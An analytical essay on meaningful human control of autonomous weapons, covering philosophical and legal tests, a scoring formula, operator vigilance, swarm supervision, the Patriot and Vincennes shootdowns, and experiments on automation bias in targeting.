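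Speaking in Geneva for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Sharkey said that a lethal autonomous weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous (ICRAC, 2018). On this reading, requiring meaningful human control would amount to banning lethal autonomous weapons. An influential philosophical account, also published in 2018, implies that he was wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

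*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with a theory of responsibility for everyday actions. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control an action if the process by which they decide responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street but cannot go out to help fails the first requirement, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. The paper extends both requirements from a single mind to people acting through a machine.

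They call their first condition tracking. The whole system, including its operators and interfaces, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander uses a sensor to find out whether children are at a target. The sensor tracks that fact if:

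1. it would report children if they were there, and
2. it would not report children if they were not there.

A correct answer on one occasion doesn't show that a system is responding to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon must also act on those facts. If the presence of children would make the commander call off the attack, it must also make the weapon hold fire.

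The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible because they had decided to drink.

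The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the tracing condition, even though the two groups together have all the necessary understanding. The two philosophers infer that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check reasonably easy.

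On this account, a person who presses "fire" at every signal makes almost no difference to whether the weapon is under human control. If the machine tracks the right reasons and somebody else understands it, the system may be under control despite that person's ignorance. Pressing the button doesn't make up for a machine that fails to track those reasons.

### A weapon nobody watches

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that robots of their time would not meet the two conditions if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, because they could not distinguish civilians from fighters reliably enough. But neither condition requires a person to be watching. They conclude that a highly autonomous weapon might meet both in the future, given better technology and institutions and the right kind of operation.

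One way to make supervision more than nominal is to simplify the surroundings. One suggestion is that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still be under control if it had its own lanes. The military equivalent might be a weapon that recognises one class of warship and operates only in waters that other ships have left. The people who launch it could then know how it would behave in every situation it was likely to meet.

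The Bakhmut swarm that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes is a harder case, because its maker expected everything in the selected area to die. The presence of a civilian or a surrendering soldier would have been a strong reason not to attack, but nothing in the maker's description suggests the drones would have responded to it. They therefore seem to fail the tracking condition, unless the crew had good grounds to think no such person would be there.

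Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They think this attack meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are wrong, and the commander understands the weapon. By that reasoning, the Bakhmut swarm might also meet both conditions if its crew wanted everyone in the area dead and knew what the drones would do.

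This is consistent, since a murderer also controls the gun, but it makes the account more useful for identifying who is responsible than for protecting people in the target area. Whether a weapon counts as under human control also depends on whose reasons are "relevant". The definition allows the reasons of operators, designers or legislators, and a weapon could track the operators' reasons but not the legislators'.

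Russian drones killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones were completely beyond their operators' control and used AI trained to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter. Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. A system that targets canisters is tracking something that may often be found near military objectives without being one, like the snow in the wolf pictures. The wrong flight path was a separate reliability failure. A person watching a live picture might have noticed the people running, but could have acted on it only with a working link and enough time.

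### McFarland's legal test

The lawyer Tim McFarland asks for less than either the lists or the philosophers. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), he notes that no treaty on the law of armed conflict mentions autonomous weapons or sets an amount of human intervention. But the law does give people duties, and he concludes that they must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they would normally have. To do that, they need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and enough ability to affect that behaviour as circumstances change.

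Whether a person's supervision is more than nominal depends on how duties are divided. The person pressing the button may need to know relatively little if other officers have verified the target, but if that person is the only one who could verify it, pressing at every signal would be only nominal supervision.

McFarland finds it harder to say how much intervention is sufficient. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but armed forces already use missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. He therefore treats this as a question of managing risk. The responsible person monitors the operation for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely, and responds to them. Autonomous weapons add some risks: complex control software, a tendency to fail in situations the developers did not plan for, and a "runaway failure" that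 nobody can stop.

A test based on existing duties is easier to defend legally than a new principle, but people disagree about what those duties require, including whether the target must be fully verified before launch. The test also doesn't address the view that humans should control even a weapon that could obey the law perfectly. Article 36 holds this view because it thinks rules such as proportionality require a person's moral judgment and are not technical problems for software to solve. A post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, suggests keeping such arguments separate from the question of control. People who fear, for example, that countries will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk could propose a minimum of human involvement as a requirement of its own.

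### The objection from ordinary weapons

McFarland's missiles and mines illustrate a wider objection from Horowitz and Scharre, who argue that a definition of control that excludes long-accepted weapons reveals little about what is new in autonomy. Commanders have used weapons without a live view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. Requiring that a person be able to abort an attack would, they argue, outlaw whole classes of weapons going back to the sling, since nobody can recall a rock once it is thrown.

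Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, retells a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof of a modern air strike, in which a pilot attacks a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Planners have already chosen and checked the target, estimated the civilian harm and loaded the coordinates. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the compound, and a computer suggests when to drop the bombs. The pilot agrees, and the bombs guide themselves by GPS. Umbrello concludes that the pilot's own control is not sufficiently meaningful, and looks for meaningful control in the armed force as a whole.

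This is a good argument against requiring "full" awareness and a universal ability to abort. It is a weaker argument that launching an autonomous weapon is like throwing a rock. A rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower aimed, so what the thrower knew is still true. The bombs in the air strike also hit a place that people had chosen. An autonomous weapon may choose its target an hour after launch, when the traffic in the area has changed. Roff and Moyes similarly say that a commander's ability to predict the outcome falls as the area grows, the time lengthens and the surroundings get more complicated.

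The more that is undecided at launch, the more important it is that the crew can abort. Being unable to abort is less dangerous when a crew fires at a fixed bunker than when it sends a drone to search a town.

### Whether control can be scored

If control is a matter of degree, it might be possible to measure it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a formula for software that states use to attack computer systems and that selects its own targets. They give each weapon a score from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, and add the scores using these weights:

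Total = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

Override measures whether an operator can abort an action. Time measures the interval between when the action becomes visible to the operator and when it becomes irreversible, from 0 if the two are simultaneous to 1 if they are hours apart.

Consider a weapon that is perfect in every respect except that it gives the operator no time at all. It scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. The pass mark depends on the target:

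Pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. If π is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875 and the weapon passes, but if the target is certainly civilian (π = 1), the pass mark rises to 0.98 and the weapon fails.

Nayak and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem. They point out that a weapon with an Override score of only 0.60 could still total 0.88 if its other scores were perfect, so they require a minimum score on each dimension as well as a check of the total. Override must reach 1 − 1/R, or about 0.93, and each of the other scores must reach π. With π at 0.85, a weapon with a Time score of 0 fails.

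The minimum for time equals π, so it is sensibly close to zero for a weapon that shoots only at things that are almost never civilian. Much like Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons, it would require hardly any time for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea.

Scoring Override and Time separately is less sensible, because a stop switch that is always available gets full marks for Override even if nobody could reach it before the damage is done. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this. The pass mark also has little to do with whether an attack is lawful. An attack on something that is 85 per cent likely to be civilian would ordinarily be illegal however well people controlled the weapon, and Nayak and colleagues say that passing does not certify compliance.

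They describe the weights and scores as illustrative. Their scores for eleven real cyber operations ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, far below the pass mark, while an imaginary, well-governed defensive system passed with 0.91. They also had three separate instances of a language model apply the same scoring guide. The instances' scores agreed closely, and all eleven operations failed again, but so did the imaginary system, with scores of 0.80 to 0.82. The method may be able to identify very poor control, but a narrow pass is weak evidence that control is adequate.

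### What human judgment is said to add

All these standards assume that a properly placed human contributes something valuable. Heller (2023) challenges this, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, maintains that the objection to these weapons does not depend on whether humans or machines perform better. It calls for scrutiny of how a machine takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgment.

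In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for that judgment by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

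Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to infer which. He argues that software only compares its inputs with patterns it has learned, and that more data will not turn this into judgment. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where fewer situations are ambiguous.

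His story supports only part of this. He had several sources of information, experience, the power to refuse and a clear sense of responsibility. He therefore met most of the conditions on the lists, but he was still wrong. That fits Heller's point about idealised soldiers at least as well as it fits Ramos's conclusion. The story is better evidence for what tracing requires, since one person understood the decision and knew he would have to answer for it. It also shows that agreement between sources can mislead a careful person. Ramos concedes that the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them, which would have given him a reason to doubt while he could still hold fire.

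## Can one person supervise a complicated control interface?

A supervisor may have good information, enough time and a working stop switch, and still overlook the one attack that ought not to happen. Sceptics think this is to be expected, because of the way human attention works. Their argument has four steps:

1. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor must know what the weapon is doing, what is around it and what it is about to do.
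2. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works gradually stop paying close attention.
3. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, hard cases, while taking away the practice that would prepare them.
4. Supervision therefore tends to fail in the very cases it is there for.

The point about rare, hard cases comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Someone who has only watched the process for months has had no practice running it by hand, and the failure is likely to be an unusual one. The job therefore needs more skill than it did before automation.

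### Attention and skill

Psychologists call the knowledge a supervisor needs situation awareness. In the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, which Puscas summarises, it has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A sailor at a ship's gun might perceive a new symbol on the screen, understand that it stands for an aircraft where no airliner should be, and foresee that it will be in range within a minute. A good display can show most of what the sailor needs to perceive, but understanding also depends on what the sailor knows from elsewhere, such as flight schedules or the position of friendly forces.

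Supervisors almost certainly need this, because nobody can deliberately stop a mistake they haven't noticed. They need less of it when supervising a gun over empty sea than one beside a shipping lane.

Evidence that people get worse at monitoring over time goes back to the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A weapons operator has more to look at than a blank dial, so the result may not apply directly, but armies do have the problem. In 2004 the commanding general at Fort Bliss, home of the US Army's air defence school, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to produce vigilance at the right moment.

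In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, and his experience with Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, goes back to the late 1970s. Puscas notes that selecting operators carefully helps, because some people stay vigilant better than others, but that error rates still rise during long periods of supervision.

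Loss of skill is difficult to separate from loss of attention, because reliable automation makes both more likely. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice trouble and take over successfully. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Hawley mentions pilots who lose basic proficiency by relying too much on automatic flight controls. He also attributes lost skill to the Army's decision, after the 1991 Gulf War, to give Patriot crews less training and staff them with less experienced people, although automated systems often require their operators to know more. This cause has little to do with psychology, and an army could reverse the decision. Simulators could restore some of the lost practice, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations that call for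 skilled intervention.

Some organisations keep people alert around complicated and dangerous equipment for years. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, though he does not think Patriot units belong on the list. Attention and skill therefore have a strong tendency to decline, but the decline is not inevitable. The sceptics' conclusion is also a matter of degree, because a supervisor who catches one mistake in three is a poor safeguard but may still stop a weapon from shooting down an airliner. Histories of accidents probably make supervision look worse than it is, since nobody investigates an accident that an alert operator prevented.

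### How many vehicles one person can manage

Engineers have tried to put a number on the limits of supervision. Suppose that a drone can work acceptably by itself for a certain period, called the neglect time, and that the operator then needs a certain period, called the interaction time, to put it right. The number of identical drones that one person can manage is:

Number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

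If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone runs unattended for a minute, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of the other four and then return to it.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that this describes a perfect operator. In practice, drones have to wait. Two may need help at once, and a person can solve only one complicated problem at a time. Or a drone may need help without the operator noticing. They therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time:

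Number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits an average of 10 seconds, the answer becomes 60 ÷ (15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4, so the operator can manage three drones instead of five.

To find out how long drones really wait, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were military officers or trainees. The drones followed a schedule, and the operators had to change it when something unexpected happened, which was seven times in the easier half-hour session and thirteen times in the harder one. There were four versions of the scheduling display, with three people using each:

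- The manual version was a table of times and targets.
- The passive version turned the table into a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to relieve them.
- The "superactive" version used the plain timeline, but the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Failure to notice caused the most delay, an average of 264 seconds of waiting compared with 35 seconds for queues. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, while others let one fly into a danger zone. The predicted number of drones per person fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display, once the delays were included. The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, was for the version that fired by itself, so even people with little left to do lost track of some drones.

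This supports the sceptics' claim that awareness fails first, but not the idea that more automation always makes awareness worse. Cummings and Mitchell had expected people using the active display to stay well informed because they were constantly dealing with the drones. But in the harder session, these people lost significantly more time to unnoticed problems than those whose computer fired by itself. They had become absorbed in perfecting the schedule.

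Only three people used each display, so one unusual person could have changed the results. The experimenters also inferred that an operator had lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, but the operator may have seen the problem and been thinking about it. They present the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) describe a similar pattern from a review of the literature, in which each extra vehicle adds less to what the operator achieves, until adding another makes the whole mission less productive.

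Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many weapons one person can supervise. A camera drone that waits ten seconds for attention only loses time, but a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it may complete its attack during that wait.

### One commander and about 100 robots

A field exercise in November 2021 seems to contradict all this. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The exercise was the last in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell. A commander stood in a closed room, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town from above. Outside, small drones and wheeled robots searched the buildings for printed tags that represented hostile fighters, bombs, civilians and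 intelligence.

Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. To respond to something new, the commander chose a tactic from a menu, such as "surveil this building", and software picked suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes without the commander steering them, and returned when their batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's account of the research, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

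The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, reached that level, and the average was about 47. The hardest period was the first 35 minutes of a shift in front of distinguished visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in the air and on the roads. During that period, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken overload, on another day, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds while the commander struggled with a failing system.

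There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures:

- Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system over the previous four years.
- Few of the swarms had 100 real vehicles. In the main shifts with one commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available and added simulated ones. When it brought 140 real vehicles, in the final shift, the two commanders shared the work.
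- The researchers could not measure visual workload, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset. They substituted an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. Watching a swarm is mostly visual work, so this is a serious gap.
- The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and some shifts had no speech data.

A more basic limitation is that workload doesn't measure situation awareness, so a commander with a low workload can still be wrong about what is happening. During one network failure, which a commander described as "flying blind," the team kept giving orders even though the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

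The formula and the field exercise can be reconciled because the formula applies to vehicles that each need separate attention, whereas a swarm commander attends to groups. A person who can manage five groups at a time can manage 100 robots if each group contains twenty and responds to a single order. The exercise shows that good software can let a person direct many robots as one group, but it does not show that a person can keep track of 100 separate situations.

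The commanders found their work hardest when they had to deal with individual vehicles, which supervising attacks may also require. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles and the commander had to pick them by hand for every order. On one occasion this commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a mix of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff standing outside. The commander of an armed swarm would be in a similar position whenever one drone out of 100 had picked the wrong target.

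The tags also removed most of the problem of identification, because the cameras could read them easily and software looked up what each one stood for. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more mistakes, and that showing the commander how likely each identification was to be correct could add to the workload. Live video might help, but in earlier exercises it was too poor and cut off too often to be much use outdoors, and inside buildings the vehicles had no contact at all. So the commander could supervise how the robots searched but had very little means of checking what they had found. The crew that launched the Bakhmut swarm apparently had even less to supervise.

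### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has two main modes. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, and operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement.

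The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence, following their rules of engagement.

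The board found many contributing causes. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit may have given no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

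Training made these problems worse. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Puscas writes that the operators in the 2003 incidents had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and Sharkey also treats both shootdowns as errors caused by having to veto quickly. But the Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and it describes the crew as launching the missile, which would put them in the loop. Waiting longer might have saved the aircraft, but the crew had little information to assess in that time, and their training discouraged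 waiting.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the missile approached the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F-18, and the missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

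The officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Because of the commanders' safeguard, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, though it still sounded harmless. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

These cases support some parts of the sceptics' argument better than others. Both crews lacked situation awareness, particularly an understanding of what they saw. The crew in the Tornado case had perceived the track correctly. There is also good evidence of inadequate skill, because the Army's own inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". There is less evidence that the operators' attention had flagged. Neither account suggests that it had, and the crew in the Tornado case would have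 done better to react more slowly. Hawley had set out the general dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

The Army responded by adding checks to the chain of command and teaching trainees to question the system's identifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving people out of the job before they were fully proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

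### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 was descending to attack them, but the airliner was climbing along its normal route.

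Puscas faults the Aegis display and overconfidence in it, but the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, placed more of the responsibility on people. The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had tracked the aircraft's climb correctly, while crew members had called out a descent. The investigators suspected that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew saw.

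The two explanations are compatible. Aegis gave the altitude as a number and did not directly show whether it was rising or falling, so somebody had to compare successive readings during a battle. The data were correct but easy to misread. The crew had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attached it to the airliner.

The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire on the airliner. The ship did not select and attack it automatically, though the case is often used as a warning about autonomous weapons. The crew was also busy, not bored, so the accident isn't evidence about the effects of long monitoring. It does show that operators can misunderstand a situation even when their screens display accurate information, as the crew did here. That matters for any proposal that relies on a person at a console to catch a machine's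 mistakes.

### Whether the interface shapes the judgement

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that tools influence what their users notice, which options they consider and what they count as a good result. She says most of the debate overlooks this and treats technology as neutral. The operator of a complex AI system cannot follow its computation, so designers add an interface to translate it. The faster and more complicated the computation, the more the interface has to leave out or simplify, and the more it steers the operator's attention.

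Schwarz's examples include ATLAS, an American programme to help the crews of ground vehicles find targets. Its software searches sensor data and gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. Anything on the list, even a family car, is a candidate for attack before the operator chooses, and the operator may pay no attention to objects that aren't on it. Schwarz concludes that AI-enabled weapons gradually reduce people's capacity for moral judgement, even when a person makes the final decision.

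The experiment with four simulated drones provides some evidence for her view, although it had a different purpose. The active display highlighted busy periods, and its users came to treat a tidy schedule as the goal, even though they still had all the information about the drones in front of them. The symbol on the Patriot screen had a similar effect. It showed the Tornado as a missile before anyone had considered what else it might be, and the crew's training gave them little reason to question it.

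But the same experiment suggests that the effect depends on the design. In the harder session, people using the plain timeline tended to keep drones waiting in queues for less time than people using the timeline with recommendations, though the difference was uncertain because there were so few participants. If some interfaces distort judgement more than others, designers can look for the better ones. Schwarz is right that no display is neutral, but neither are the paper maps that commanders have long used to make serious decisions. Her stronger claim, that the space for moral judgement keeps shrinking as AI improves, needs evidence that better design cannot make up for faster machines.

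### What better design and training can do

Designers' oldest solution to a complicated interface is to show operators less. Early interfaces often displayed whatever the engineers considered important. In human-centred design, which emerged in the 1980s, designers instead study what operators need and test successive versions with them. Studies of reconnaissance drones, for example, showed that operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed, not about the aircraft's roll or pitch, so designers looked for ways to free them from flying the aircraft.

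Puscas warns against simplifying the interface too far. A display can hide a system's complexity, but many specialists doubt that it can reduce it. An operator who sees only a simple screen is then poorly placed to respond when something goes wrong in the system. The order to make the launchers ready was very simple, which was part of the problem.

Some fixes are more specific. A display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The Ministry of Defence notes that the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. Software that compared unknown tracks with those procedures might have given the Patriot crew a reason to hesitate. Such changes would cost little, but they are easy to think of only after the accident. Hawley says that specialists in human performance can predict well what kinds of mistakes people will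 make, but not when or how often. They also give better advice once a prototype exists, but by then a military programme's schedule and budget usually leave little room to change it.

To keep the operator's attention from wandering, an interface might send occasional alerts asking them to check the system's status. A British defence study that Puscas cites suggests giving operators specific objects to search for or anomalies to explore, because active searching keeps people engaged. Endsley told Puscas that the real answer is to give people meaningful tasks. Another expert Puscas interviewed doubted that anyone can easily make sense of a sudden event after a long quiet spell, "no matter how good the interface is".

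Meaningful work keeps an operator involved, but it means taking tasks back from the machine, and too many tasks produce the overload that automation was supposed to prevent. Alerts cannot remove this tension. Hawley accepts that people who insist on controlling too much could be overwhelmed when facing a large salvo of missiles.

A more ambitious interface would monitor the supervisor. In earlier laboratory work by members of Adams's group, a system estimated people's workload as they worked and adjusted how much the automation did, and their performance improved. At Fort Campbell, however, stress seems to have raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which inflated the estimates of their physical effort. A weapon that took over tasks based on such estimates might do so because its supervisor was frightened, possibly when the supervisor had noticed something important.

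Explanations could help an operator who doesn't know why the software has picked a target. Puscas distinguishes explanations given afterwards from displays that show what a system is doing at the time. An explanation afterwards can help the operator understand the system better before the next engagement, but during an attack the operator needs the live display. Both have drawbacks. The most powerful models are generally the hardest to explain, and LIME, a common method for explaining models, has sometimes been unreliable. An explanation is also one more thing to read, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make the operator trust it more. Experiments on automation bias examine this danger directly.

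A good interface cannot compensate for a crew that does not understand the weapon, so supervision also depends heavily on training. Hawley argues that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when to trust the system and when to question it. The Patriot crews had instead learned set procedures, so they handled unexpected situations as badly as the software they were supervising.

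Machine learning makes this kind of training harder. If the software keeps learning after a crew has trained with it, the weapon may behave differently in the field, and even its developers may be unable to predict how. Puscas describes proposals for operators and AI systems to train together, and for software that alerts its operator to uncertain cases and requests help. Research on such training was at an early stage when she wrote. Those alerts would help only if the software could detect its own doubtful cases, and Patriot's computer gave the crew no sign that the Tornado was a doubtful case.

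## Approving targets that a machine recommends

An attack on a recommended target needs an officer's approval, whereas a sailor watching an automatic gun can let a mistaken attack happen by doing nothing. The danger is that the officer will agree too easily, so the question is whether the approval adds anything to the machine's recommendation.

An officer's approval improves on the machine's recommendations only if the officer is more likely to refuse a wrong target than a right one. If an officer turned down one recommendation in twenty more or less at random, it would look from the records as if somebody was exercising judgement, but the proportion of mistakes among the approved targets would be about the same as in the machine's list.

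The usual worry is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it, or without looking for such evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) count reliance on a machine as bias only when it exceeds what the machine's reliability justifies, which makes bias harder to demonstrate than it sounds.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

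When the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper mock-up of the display, which they describe in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. Sixty-four students, who had trained for an hour and a half and passed a quiz, each worked through two scenarios in which they chose a missile to send to a target that had just appeared. The display listed facts about the missiles in both scenarios, and in one it also ranked three candidates with shaded circles, the darkest marking the computer's recommendation. Half of the students also received intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

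The students decided faster with the circles, but the circles made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. However, students with the circles gave significantly more wrong answers when the computer's top recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Some of that difference may have come from the extra intelligence, which probably made the problem harder with or without advice. The students were also choosing a missile, not deciding whether to attack. Still, they were picking from a ranked list, so the problem may not be limited to systems that offer a single recommendation, which Sharkey rejects at his level 3. Cummings and Guerlain dropped the recommendations from their next prototype, in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach the target and the operator would choose among them unaided.

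Cummings and Guerlain cite a cleaner comparison, an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice building up on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

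In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators for twelve rounds, after a reminder that their mistakes could kill children. In each round they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot randomly agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

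When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identifications 58.3 per cent of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with different versions of the robot on a screen, participants again reversed their identifications in most cases of disagreement.

The participants still used some of their own judgement. They were more likely to change an answer that was wrong than one that was right. If they had chosen which answers to change at random, their accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46 per cent. They were also less willing to change their minds if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies.

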